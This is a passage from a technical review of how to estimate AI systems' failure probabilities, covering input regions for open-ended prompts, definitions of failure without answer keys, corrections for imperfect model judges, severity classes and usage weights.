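A vendor's general figure can't replace this kind of claim, even if the vendor has measured it perfectly. If the overall failure probability is λ and a group accounts for a share w of all use, the group's own failure probability can be as high as

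$$\min\left(1,\frac{\lambda}{w}\right)$$

because all the failures might fall on that group. With an overall rate of 1%, a group with 2% of all use could have a failure rate of 50%. For a group with 1% of use or less, the general figure sets no limit at all. The vendor would have to publish results by type of task so that the group could apply its own weights, and the group would still have to agree with the vendor's definition of failure.

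### Missing records

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) takes a position between these two. Pan, Hong and Xie adopt the four groups of measures from Rabanser and colleagues and add two more, which cover whether people can stop and reverse an agent's failures and whether they can audit and constrain its decisions. They call mean task success, on its own, the least informative kind of evidence. But they keep the classical definition of reliability, provided that a reliability claim comes with a definition of failure, a range of operating conditions and evidence.

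Pan and colleagues see the main obstacle as missing data. Their example is California's records of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode, from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had 224 such events and Zoox had 58, but Waymo drove so much further that its rate was lower, at 0.083 events per 1,000 miles against 0.593 for Zoox. For agents, the equivalent of mileage could be hours of work or tool calls, which public incident records rarely include. The Replit, Operator and New York cases are therefore examples of what can go wrong, and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

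*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) tries to make a profile of separate properties something an examiner could check, by setting minimum standards and listing the changes that would invalidate a profile. Nobody has yet compiled such profiles for real deployments, so their value for predicting failures is unknown.

### Conditional failure probabilities

The objection about missing conditions is much stronger for agents in general than for one agent in one job. An airline that uses an agent only for refunds has records of the requests, knows which tools the agent can use, and can define a wrong refund. It can then use that definition to estimate the probability that the agent will fail with those customers over the next three months. The airline has to test again if the agent gets a new tool.

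*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the classical formula in this way to workflows with several agents. The assessor supplies test results for each agent, a usage log or an assumed usage profile, and the rule that combines the agents' outputs. The method computes the weighted sum over categories of input, using a range of weights if the log is short.

The twelve measures also depend on the three missing conditions. Averaging over GAIA's 165 questions assumes a task distribution in which each question is equally likely. A fault probability of 20% is part of an environment, and the answer key defines failure. The benchmark's makers and the researchers made these choices for the experiments, and the choices may not suit anyone's actual use. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, the team's online summary, reports that the same agent's scores vary substantially between benchmarks.

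Rabanser and colleagues accept much of this. They call their measures a first step and cite safety standards as a reason to define failures, operating conditions and use more formally later. They point out that software reliability engineering also began with counts of defects and only later developed its formal models. Zhao, who argues the opposite side, leaves a full method for agents to future research because it would have to cover tool access, permissions, human intervention and harmful side effects. The two sides disagree mainly about how much an assessor can claim today.

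### What one probability can do

A failure probability gives a prediction that people can check later. If an airline's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month and its failure probability is 0.02, the airline should expect about 200 failures a month and can hire enough staff to deal with them. If 600 occur, the estimate was wrong or conditions have changed. An outcome consistency of 0.8 doesn't imply any particular number of failures.

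Separate measures also don't show which of two agents is better overall when one is more consistent and the other more robust. An overall score does, but only once the measures have been given weights. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public comments on research papers, criticises Rabanser and colleagues for giving users no guidance on choosing those weights, and adds that combining correlated measures could count the same quality twice.

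A nearly useless agent can get a perfect overall score. Suppose an agent completes the same 1% of tasks on every run, with the same steps and costs, regardless of how the tasks are worded or what faults occur, and always predicts correctly which tasks it will complete. It would score 1 for consistency, robustness and predictability while failing 99% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to be read alongside accuracy, which would reveal the high failure rate. But accuracy is one minus a failure probability on the benchmark's tasks.

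Probabilities can be used without treating all failures alike. The airline can set one limit on the probability of a wrong refund and a much stricter one on the probability of disclosing another customer's data. Zhao also separates failures by severity, counting only the serious ones.

Probabilities also show which weaknesses to fix first. Zhao cites a 1984 study of IBM software in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

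## Can open-ended inputs be divided into useful regions?

The cell method computes a weighted sum over regions of the input space, and defining those regions was already difficult for images, before anyone tried the method on language. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), and dividing each number's range into only ten intervals gives 10³⁰⁷² cells.

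### From points to photographs

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao and colleagues first compressed the images with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that reduces an image to a few numbers and rebuilds an approximate copy from them. They used 8 numbers for each MNIST digit and 16 for each CIFAR-10 photograph, then divided this smaller space into cells and estimated each cell's usage weight. To find a cell's failure rate, they took many images belonging to the cell and tested the classifier on small random changes to each image's pixels.

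Even the compressed space has too many cells to check. If each of the 8 numbers that encode a digit ranges from −3 to 3, cells with sides of 0.1 divide the space into about 170 trillion regions. The researchers ranked the cells by usage weight and checked only the highest-ranked ones.

| Dataset | Cells checked | Test error | Unweighted average over cells | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
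| MNIST | 170,000 | 0.024 | 0.107 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 0.085 | 0.238 | 0.234 |

At the published times per cell, this takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues don't report what share of use the checked cells cover. They suggest adding cells until they cover, say, 99% of use, and assigning the remaining cells a failure rate of 1. This is cautious, but the resulting estimate is useless if coverage is poor. With 90% coverage, the unchecked cells alone would add 0.1 to the failure probability.

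The estimate was about a quarter of the test error in the two-dimensional example, but it is nearly three times the test error for CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to robustness. The test error counts mistakes on the original photographs, while the estimate counts mistakes on altered copies, where ordinary image classifiers make many more errors. In their own CIFAR-10 experiment, each pixel value could change by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit for attacks. The copies also start from images that the autoencoder has rebuilt, and these tend to be blurred. The blur alone may cause a classifier trained on sharp photographs to make more mistakes, though neither paper measures this effect.

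For people who send ordinary photographs like those in the test set, the failure probability is about 0.085. The estimate of 0.234 would apply to a camera that adds this kind of noise. Choosing one figure over the other can change which classifier is judged more reliable. Dong and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 classifier on deliberately altered images, and their method gave it a lower estimated failure probability than the first, although its test error was higher (0.163 compared with 0.085).

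Their later version of the method no longer lists cells. The assessor takes the photographs already collected, draws k of them at random, tests small changes around each, and computes

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\hat\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

where λᵢ is the failure rate around photograph i and wᵢ is the estimated density of use there. The cost now depends on k and not on the number of possible cells, so the method can handle images of 256 × 256 pixels from a simulated underwater vehicle.

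But the formula counts popularity twice. If the collected photographs reflect real use, as the method assumes, common kinds already appear more often in the sample, and the formula then gives them extra weight. Suppose 90% of the images in real use are of one kind, with a failure rate of 0.01, and 10% are of another, with a failure rate of 0.2. The true failure probability is 0.029. If both kinds take up the same amount of space, the first is nine times as dense, and the formula gives about 0.012. A plain average over the sampled photographs would estimate the true probability correctly.

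### The number of possible prompts

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts of 20 tokens. Almost all are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁸⁰ made sense, 10²⁰ would remain. Checking them at 0.04 seconds each, the speed of the two-dimensional example, would take more than 100 billion years.

Adding one small photograph, with each colour value divided into ten steps, raises the number of possible inputs from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10³¹⁷², and adding a 10,000-token document raises it to about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Attachments also change what a prompt means. The correct answer to "What is the total?" depends on the attached invoice, so a region defined only by the typed words can't have a single correct answer.

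The number of possible inputs doesn't by itself rule out dividing text into regions. There are far fewer possible short prompts than possible small photographs, and sampling avoids the need to check every input in either case. For images, though, the correct label for each sampled photograph also applied to the images close to it. The correct answer to a sampled prompt can be extended in the same way only if neighbouring prompts have the same answer.

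### Small edits and full rewrites

r-separation needs a gap between inputs with different correct answers. In language a single word can close it. "Which of these medicines is safe in pregnancy?" and "Which of these medicines is not safe in pregnancy?" need opposite answers. "I'm expecting a baby, so what can I take from this list?" has hardly a word in common with the first question but needs the same answer.

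Such neighbours are easy to find. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits to test examples from ten language datasets, usually to change the correct answer. One dataset asks whether a sentence about two photographs is true. Changing "two" dogs to "three", or replacing one photograph with a similar one, made a true sentence false. Most edits took between one and three minutes, so an expert could write a thousand in about a week.

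The models of the time did much worse on the edited examples. On BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy fell from 86% to 71%, and the model got a question and all its edited versions right in only 59% of cases. On the photograph task, accuracy fell from 76% to 61%. Those models are out of date, but the closeness of the two answers depends only on the questions, so it will be the same for any model.

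For some tasks, a program can now generate both neighbouring inputs that should have the same answer as the original and ones that should have a different answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a procedure that either paraphrases a mathematics problem, which shouldn't change the answer, or changes one of its numbers, which should.

A model that ignores a small edit can look robust when it is wrong. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 programming problems and swapped a crucial word, such as "max" for "min". Of the programs that models wrote for the edited problems, 46% still passed the original tests, so the models had solved the old problem instead of the new one. Some of the other 54% may have been broken, so the share of correct adaptations could be lower than 54%. If both versions of a problem were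 in one cell, an assessor would count the programs that solved the old version as successes.

Counting edits is a crude way to measure distance, but replacing it with embeddings may not restore the gap. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. The negation was closer to the headline in eight of nine embedding models and tied with the paraphrase in the ninth. One model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94, so any region around the headline wide enough to include the paraphrase also includes the negation.

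The headline is a less common case. For the closest paraphrases in Cao's dataset, the paraphrase was nearer to the original than the negation was 77% of the time. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 embedding models and found that a negated sentence was at least as close to the original as a paraphrase in 29% of cases. The same happened in 31% of cases when a word was replaced with its opposite, and in 21% when the roles of who did what to whom were swapped.

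Training affects how well an embedding separates prompts with different answers. The best model in that comparison was a version of Sentence-T5, and *When Claims Evolve* (2025) reports that Sentence-T5 is highly sensitive to negation, probably because its training included pairs of contradictory sentences. But r-separation allows no exceptions, and negation is only one way to change an answer. To separate the earlier questions about 91 and 97, an embedding would have to reflect which numbers are prime. A distance that always separated prompts with different answers would in effect solve the tasks, so an assessor could use it to mark the model's answers directly.

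### Four kinds of region

An assessor can still group prompts without such a distance. The main options are sets of paraphrases, clusters of nearby embeddings, task categories taken from usage logs, and groups of about equally difficult prompts.

| Region | Do members share a correct answer? | Are their failure rates alike? | Can a new prompt be assigned reliably? | Do the regions cover all use? |
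|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase set | Yes, if the task has a definite answer and the rewording is sound | Partly | Only by judging whether the meaning is the same | No finite list does |
| Embedding cluster | No | Slightly more than for random prompts | Yes, by a fixed rule | Yes, if every prompt joins its nearest cluster |
| Task category | No | Often not | Mostly, with borderline cases | Yes, with a category for "other" |
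| Difficulty group | No | Probably the most alike | Often only after other models have tried it | Only for prompts already tried |

A paraphrase set is useful only if its members keep the original meaning. For *perturber*, a software library that rewords prompts, Tran (2026) had a language model judge whether 313 altered texts still meant the same as the originals. The judge accepted all layout changes, 74% of changes to individual words, such as typos and synonyms, and 15% of edits designed to change the content. Errors like these can greatly inflate a reliable model's measured failure rate. If 5% of the supposed paraphrases have a different correct answer and the model gives it, the assessor will count those answers as failures, and a model with a true failure rate of 1% would appear to fail about 6% of the time.

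Even sound paraphrases can differ in difficulty. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the variation in a model's performance due to the task from the variation due to wording. According to Tran, it found that wording accounts for up to half of the variation. In Tran's own tests on multiple-choice science questions, swapping easily confused words hardly changed any model's average score but changed about fifty of each model's answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

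### Failure rates among near-identical prompts

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) provides the best recent measurement of how alike neighbouring inputs are. Researchers at Google gave 18 current models 136 families of four closely related prompts, more than half of them with images, and ran each prompt six times. The tasks are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The four prompts in a family test the same skill at about the same difficulty, but they differ in names, layout or pictures and may have different answers.

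When a model failed one prompt in a family, it usually passed the others, although a model that lacked the necessary skill should fail them all. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had just one failure across the four prompts. The correlation between results within a family was only 0.09 to 0.20, where 0 means that one prompt gives no information about the others and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together.

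For a model that fails 5% of the time, a correlation ρ makes the chance of failing a second prompt

$$0.05+0.95\rho\ \text{ after a failure},\qquad 0.05\,(1-\rho)\ \text{ after a success}$$

With ρ between 0.09 and 0.20, a failure on one prompt raises the chance of failing its sibling from 5% to between 14% and 24%, so a developer looking for bugs would benefit from searching nearby. But a success lowers the chance only to between 4% and 4.6%, so an assessor of a mostly successful model learns very little from one passed test about the prompts around it.

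In one family of four spatial puzzle prompts, the failure rate varied widely from prompt to prompt. On one prompt, 15 of the 18 models failed at least once, and 78 of the 108 runs were wrong (72%). On the other three together, 11 of 324 runs were wrong (3%). The researchers had checked that all four prompts followed the same logic and had clear answers.

These correlations are probably lower than they would be in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several models had failed, which removed the many families that are easy for every model. Including those would increase the differences between families and make members of the same family look more alike. The families also aren't paraphrase sets, so their results don't measure the effect of rewording alone.

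### Grouping by topic or by difficulty

Clustering prompts by their embeddings does little better. *PROMPT2BOX* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) grouped 500 prompts this way and found that the quality scores of models' answers were only 9% closer together for neighbouring prompts than for random pairs. The researchers attribute this to embeddings mostly capturing the topic. "Write a romantic story" and "Write a romantic adventure story about a robot" have similar embeddings, but the second has more requirements that a model can fail to meet. When the researchers added a measure of how specific each prompt is, the figure rose to 13%. The models were old, including Llama 2, so the percentages may differ for current systems.

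Task categories from usage logs can also have this weakness, because some tools that produce them, such as Anthropic's Clio, start by clustering embeddings. None of these studies measures how much failure rates vary within such categories. Benchmark results suggest that they can vary a lot. For example, GPT-4o's scores differed greatly between the two reading tests in one HIP-LLM category.

Broad categories separate some weaknesses, especially for models that handle images. Kelly and colleagues measured the share of prompt families in which a model would answer every prompt correctly in all four runs. For the top nine models, this share was 83% to 97% for text prompts and 64% to 89% for prompts with images. The gap was 8 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 46 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

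A model's strong and weak categories can also change with its settings. With high reasoning effort, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 69.9% on visual ones. With low effort, it scored 55.1% and 66.8%, so visual tasks became its stronger category. An assessor who merges categories because their failure rates are similar may have to separate them again after such a change.

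Grouping prompts by difficulty seems more promising, but human performance is a poor guide to what is difficult for models. In the same study, human volunteers did worst on mathematics and language and best on vision, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower types of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

Other models' failures are a better guide to which prompts a model will fail. In prompt families where at least three models failed, the hardest prompt accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. *FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks by such shared failures. Clustering the tasks by their text alone left 45% outside any group, while relying mainly on which models had failed each task left out only 3%. The 25 resulting groups still overlapped heavily, scoring 0.12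 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation.

The drawback is that someone has to run a new prompt on several models and judge all their answers before knowing which difficulty group it belongs to. Running it on the model under assessment and judging one more answer would then take little extra work. Difficulty groups are more useful for deciding where to test next. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) investigates a version that needs only the text, using similarities between prompts to choose which apparent successes to run again.

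### Sharing a label or a failure rate

A cell of images let testers apply one correct label to many new inputs and use one failure rate for all of them. With open-ended inputs, only paraphrase sets can share a correct answer, and only when the task has a definite one. Inputs in the same embedding cluster, task category or difficulty group can share a failure rate at most. As with strata, one failure rate per group is enough for the weighted sum if the tests in each group are a random sample of its real use.

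Since no list of paraphrase sets can cover all use, an assessor would build them around a sample of real prompts, much as Dong and colleagues build regions around sampled photographs. Whether this saves anything depends on the cost of correct answers. Suppose finding the answer to a prompt costs 10 units and running and checking one wording costs 1. A budget of 11,000 pays for 1,000 prompts in one wording each, or for about 785 prompts in four wordings each, which makes 3,140 runs. If results for different wordings of a prompt have a correlation of ρ, those runs are worth

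$$\frac{3140}{1+3\rho}$$

independent tests. If the task and the wording each account for half of the variation, ρ is 0.5 and the runs are worth about 1,260 tests, a quarter more than the single wordings. If ρ is 0.9, they are worth only about 850, and the assessor should have spent the money on more prompts.

The calculation holds only if the paraphrases resemble what people type and a program can compare each reply with the known answer. A request for a poem or a business plan has no single correct answer to compare against, so the saving disappears.

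## What counts as a failure when no label set exists

The cell method assumes a definition of failure. People may disagree about the right label for a blurred digit, but once they agree on one, a program can check the classifier's output against it. With a free-form answer, such as a short apology to a customer, someone still has to judge whether each new answer is good enough, and two careful people may disagree.

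Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define a language model's reliability relative to a stated definition of failure and a stated scoring method, and let the assessor choose both.

### What can replace the label

| Replacement | Suits | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Code and calculations | Accepting a wrong program that happens to pass |
| Reference answer | Factual questions | Rejecting a correct answer that differs from the reference |
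| Written specification | Tasks with rules, such as taking orders | Leaving out a kind of failure that nobody foresaw |
| Human ratings | Almost anything, in small numbers | Disagreement between raters |
| Model judge | Almost anything, in large numbers | Error rates that change with the task and the model |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Questions with one short answer | Accepting an error that the model makes every time |

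Unit tests come closest to a label, because a program either passes or fails. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used them to test how much the definition of success matters. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 257 basic Python problems from the MBPP dataset. It solved 47.1% when only the first attempt counted and 49.4% when it could pass on any of three attempts, a difference of six problems. They conclude that the reliability estimate is only moderately sensitive to the definition.

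That conclusion may not hold outside coding. Both criteria use the same tests, so nobody had to judge an answer, and a programmer with those tests can discard the failed attempts. A patient given three different answers about a dose can't tell which is right, so counting only the best of three would hide the failures. The small gain shows that the model mostly failed the same problems each time. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 47% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 85% of the time.

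A reference answer works well for a date or a name, but less well for an explanation. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people and a model judge both graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. People marked 28% of the answers wrong, and the judge marked 38% wrong. The judge's figure was higher because it rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, but accepted only 3% of the answers that people rejected. Some of the answers that only the judge rejected were correct but less specific than it required.

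Judges detect errors better when they have something to compare against. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three judges had F1 scores of about 0.2 without the source text and between 0.34 and 0.48 with it. F1 combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its flags that are actual errors.

A written specification can leave out some kinds of failure. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's ordering agent for food and drink brands. The agent's built-in judge scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation. It had no category for keeping track of the cart or for waiting until the customer confirms an order. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about such defects and filed 113 of them under "brand voice". None of the notes stopped a release, because the automatic check before release reacted only to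 crashes and a few fixed rules. In one batch of 100 conversations, that check found no failures, while people found 23 distinct defects.

All the other methods are usually judged against human ratings, but people disagree too. If two raters differ on 3% of answers, a claim that 1% of answers are failures depends on which rater you follow. The statistical corrections below assume somebody has settled such disagreements.

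Images raise the same problems. A question about a picture can have a definite answer, and when a simulator draws the scene, as in the driving tests, the software already contains that answer. An open request to describe a photograph has no answer key, since a description can leave things out as well as invent them. For generated images, Hu and colleagues (2023) proposed TIFA, in which a language model turns the prompt into questions, such as how many dogs there are, and a second model answers them from the image. This can catch a missing dog but not a hand with six fingers, because the prompt never mentioned fingers.

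### Agreement in meaning

An assessor without any of these can ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. Exact wording is no guide, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues published a measure in *Nature* that deals with this, called semantic entropy. A language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If a share pₖ of the answers falls in group k, the semantic entropy is

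$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

If ten answers all have the same meaning, their entropy is 0. If five have one meaning, three another and two a third, it is 1.03, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. Farquhar and colleagues tested this measure on 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy that ignored meaning. The models, such as Llama 2, are now old.

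The grouping step also makes errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. It missed 9 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. Missing a similar pair splits one meaning into two groups, which makes a consistent model look uncertain.

A bigger limitation is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If its training data contain a popular misconception, all ten answers may repeat it, and the entropy is then 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the measure only for errors that vary from one attempt to the next. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi et al., 2025) later showed that small changes to a prompt could turn even a reliably correct answer into a wrong one given with high certainty.

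Semantic entropy therefore measures stability rather than astuteness, and has the same weakness as the vote in empty cells. It can help an assessor decide which answers to check first, but it can't supply the failure rate for a weighted sum.

Taking a majority vote among several model judges, instead of relying on one, would still keep many of the errors the judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared model judges on seven sets of graded answers, and on all seven the judges agreed with one another more than with the correct grades.

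### The arithmetic of an imperfect judge

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are failures, and a judge flags 2% of the good answers and misses 10% of the bad ones. Among 10,000 answers, the judge flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 198 of the 9,900 good ones. The measured failure rate is then 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the 288 flagged answers are false alarms.

If λ is the true failure rate, a the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate, the reported rate r is

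$$r=\lambda(1-m)+(1-\lambda)a$$

Solving for λ gives

$$\lambda=\frac{r-a}{1-m-a}$$

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.01, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

An assessor has to estimate a and m by having people check some of the same answers as the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that takes this into account. Written for failure rates, the variance behind it is

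$$\frac{1}{(1-m-a)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2a(1-a)}{n_g}+\frac{\lambda^2m(1-m)}{n_b}\right]$$

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge assesses, and n_g and n_b are the numbers of good and bad answers that people check. Judging more answers automatically shrinks only the first term.

If people check 1,000 random answers in the example, about 990 will be good and 10 bad. Even with unlimited automatic verdicts, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the interval runs from 0 to 2%. The human count of failures alone has a margin of only 0.6 points. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human count and uses the judge only to refine it. With these error rates, it would make the estimate from the same 1,000 checks as precise as a human count from about 1,380.

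Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate beats human checks alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be about 85% accurate when half of the answers are failures, and their formula requires just over 99% when 1% are failures. They tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. None met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

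Uncertainty about false alarms also restricts how low a failure rate an assessor can demonstrate. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test of whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. Suppose the judge in the example assesses a model that never fails, after people have checked 1,000 good answers to estimate the judge's false-alarm rate. By their formula, the model would typically pass only if the limit is above about 0.8%. For a limit of 0.1%, people would have to check about 68,000 good answers. Without the judge, they could support the same 0.1% claim by checking 3,000 random answers and finding no failures.

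People can remove this floor by reviewing every answer the judge flags. Suppose it flags 200 of 10,000 answers and all 200 turn out to be false alarms. With 95% confidence, real failures that the judge would flag then make up less than 0.03% of answers. If the judge misses 10% of failures, the upper limit on the total failure rate is 0.03%/0.9, or about one in 3,000. This takes 200 human checks, compared with about 9,000 to reach the same limit without the judge.

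The limit still depends on the miss rate, and the method stops working when the judge misses a kind of failure entirely, as the release check for the ordering agent did. With no flags and a miss rate of 100%, the correction formula becomes zero divided by zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people still have to read transcripts.

### Judges' errors on different models

The correction also fails if the judge's error rates were measured on answers from a model other than the one being assessed. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges assess two small models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, which would be 1 for a judge that flags answers at random.

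| Subject | Judge | Answers by Gemma 3 12B | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.82 | 0.47 |

In biology, both judges did much worse on one model's answers than on the other's. When Fiedler used the same error rates for both models, a corrected comparison ranked the better model below the worse one, with high confidence.

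When failures are rare, a small mismatch is enough to distort the estimate. If a new version of the model in the earlier example writes answers that raise the judge's false-alarm rate from 2% to 3%, the old correction gives a failure rate of 2.1% instead of 1%.

A model judge's errors also depend on its instructions. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested how four model judges decided whether answers violated human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar had 14 to 20 misses per false alarm when its instructions contained no examples, and about five when they did.

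Overall agreement with people can hide such errors. If 1% of answers are failures, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, is 0 for this judge. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports a second check of its judge on newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On two of the measured properties, agreement was high but kappa was low, because nearly all the answers had the same label. The two error rates, each with a confidence interval, are more useful to an assessor.

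### A guarantee for the judge

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound a judge's overall error rate without setting data aside for testing. They start with a guardrail model, which labels answers as safe or unsafe, and adjust it on n labelled examples. A judge that has learned from the examples may simply have memorised them, so its error rate on them is probably too low. PAC-Bayes theory adds a penalty that depends on how much information the adjustment contains. In one form, the bound is

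$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat e\,\|\,e)\le\frac{K\ln 2+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}}{n}$$

Here ê is the error rate on the examples, e is the true error rate, K is the length in bits of a code for the adjustment, and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The left side measures how far apart the two rates are:

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat e\,\|\,e)=\hat e\ln\frac{\hat e}{e}+(1-\hat e)\ln\frac{1-\hat e}{1-e}$$

The guaranteed limit is the largest e that satisfies the bound. It is low only if the judge makes few errors on the examples and the code is short relative to n.

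Standard fine-tuning needs a code of about a million bits or more, and the limit was then 1, which says nothing. Lamb and colleagues restrict the adjustment so severely that, for one model with 8 billion parameters, its numbers fit into 80 bits. These are their best results for five guardrail models with up to 8 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Error rate on test data | Guaranteed limit |
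|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.360–0.395 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.258–0.305 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.178–0.322 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.169–0.226 |

The restriction makes the judges somewhat less accurate. On BeaverTails, their error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than with standard fine-tuning. The restriction helps mainly with small datasets, but even there, a simple bound from held-out data became tighter once about 10% of the examples were set aside.

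The limits on the judge's error rate are too high to support a claim that failures are rare. The reported failure rate can differ from the true one by as much as the judge's overall error rate. With the lowest limit in the table, 0.169, a reported rate of 2.9% would mean only that the true rate is below about 20%. The limit also doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples are independent draws from the same prompts and answers that the judge will be used on, and that every answer has a definite correct label. It covers one fixed combination of model, system prompt, decoding settings and mix of prompts. If any of these changes, the old certificate no longer applies, because the answers change too and may be harder to judge, as one of the two models' answers were in the biology test. Lamb and colleagues note that an unchanged judge needs only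 one pass over a new labelled sample to be recertified, but people have to label that sample first.

### Separate sums for separate harms

A single failure rate counts a wrong date and dangerous medical advice equally. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish reliability from safety for this reason. A system can be safe but unreliable if it fails often but harmlessly, or reliable but unsafe if it fails rarely but catastrophically. The ordering agent's scoring had the same problem. In one test scenario, a customer with dairy in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and then asks to confirm the order. The judge classified this scenario under "brand voice", together with tone problems.

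The weighted sum can handle severity if the assessor computes it once for each class of failure c:

$$\lambda_c=\sum_i W_i\,\lambda_{i,c}$$

W is again a category's share of use, and λ with the subscripts i and c is the rate of class-c failures in category i. If each failed answer counts only in its most serious class, the class totals add up to the overall failure probability. In this invented example, an assistant answers three kinds of question:

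| Category | Share of use | Minor failures | Dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.00001 |
| General facts | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |
| Medical questions | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.0225 | 0.00056 |

Medical questions account for about 4% of the minor failures but 90% of the dangerous ones. The overall failure probability is 0.023, and removing every dangerous failure would lower it by only about 0.0006.

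The judge's error rates also need to be measured separately for each class. If 0.055% of answers are dangerous, and the judge misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, the measured rate is 0.55%, ten times the true rate. But that is only about 55 flags in 10,000 answers, so a doctor could read them all and find the five or so that are actually dangerous.

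## Can usage weights be measured, and how long do they hold?

All these sums, for both minor and dangerous failures, need usage weights. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no data on real use, so they based their weights on benchmark sizes. The companies behind the largest chat services now publish usage figures that an assessor could use instead, and comparing successive editions shows how quickly the shares change.

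### Published shares of use

In September 2025 Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues released *How People Use ChatGPT*. In its announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI called it the largest study of consumer use to date. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary, the researchers randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025. All the messages came from logged-in adults with consumer accounts.

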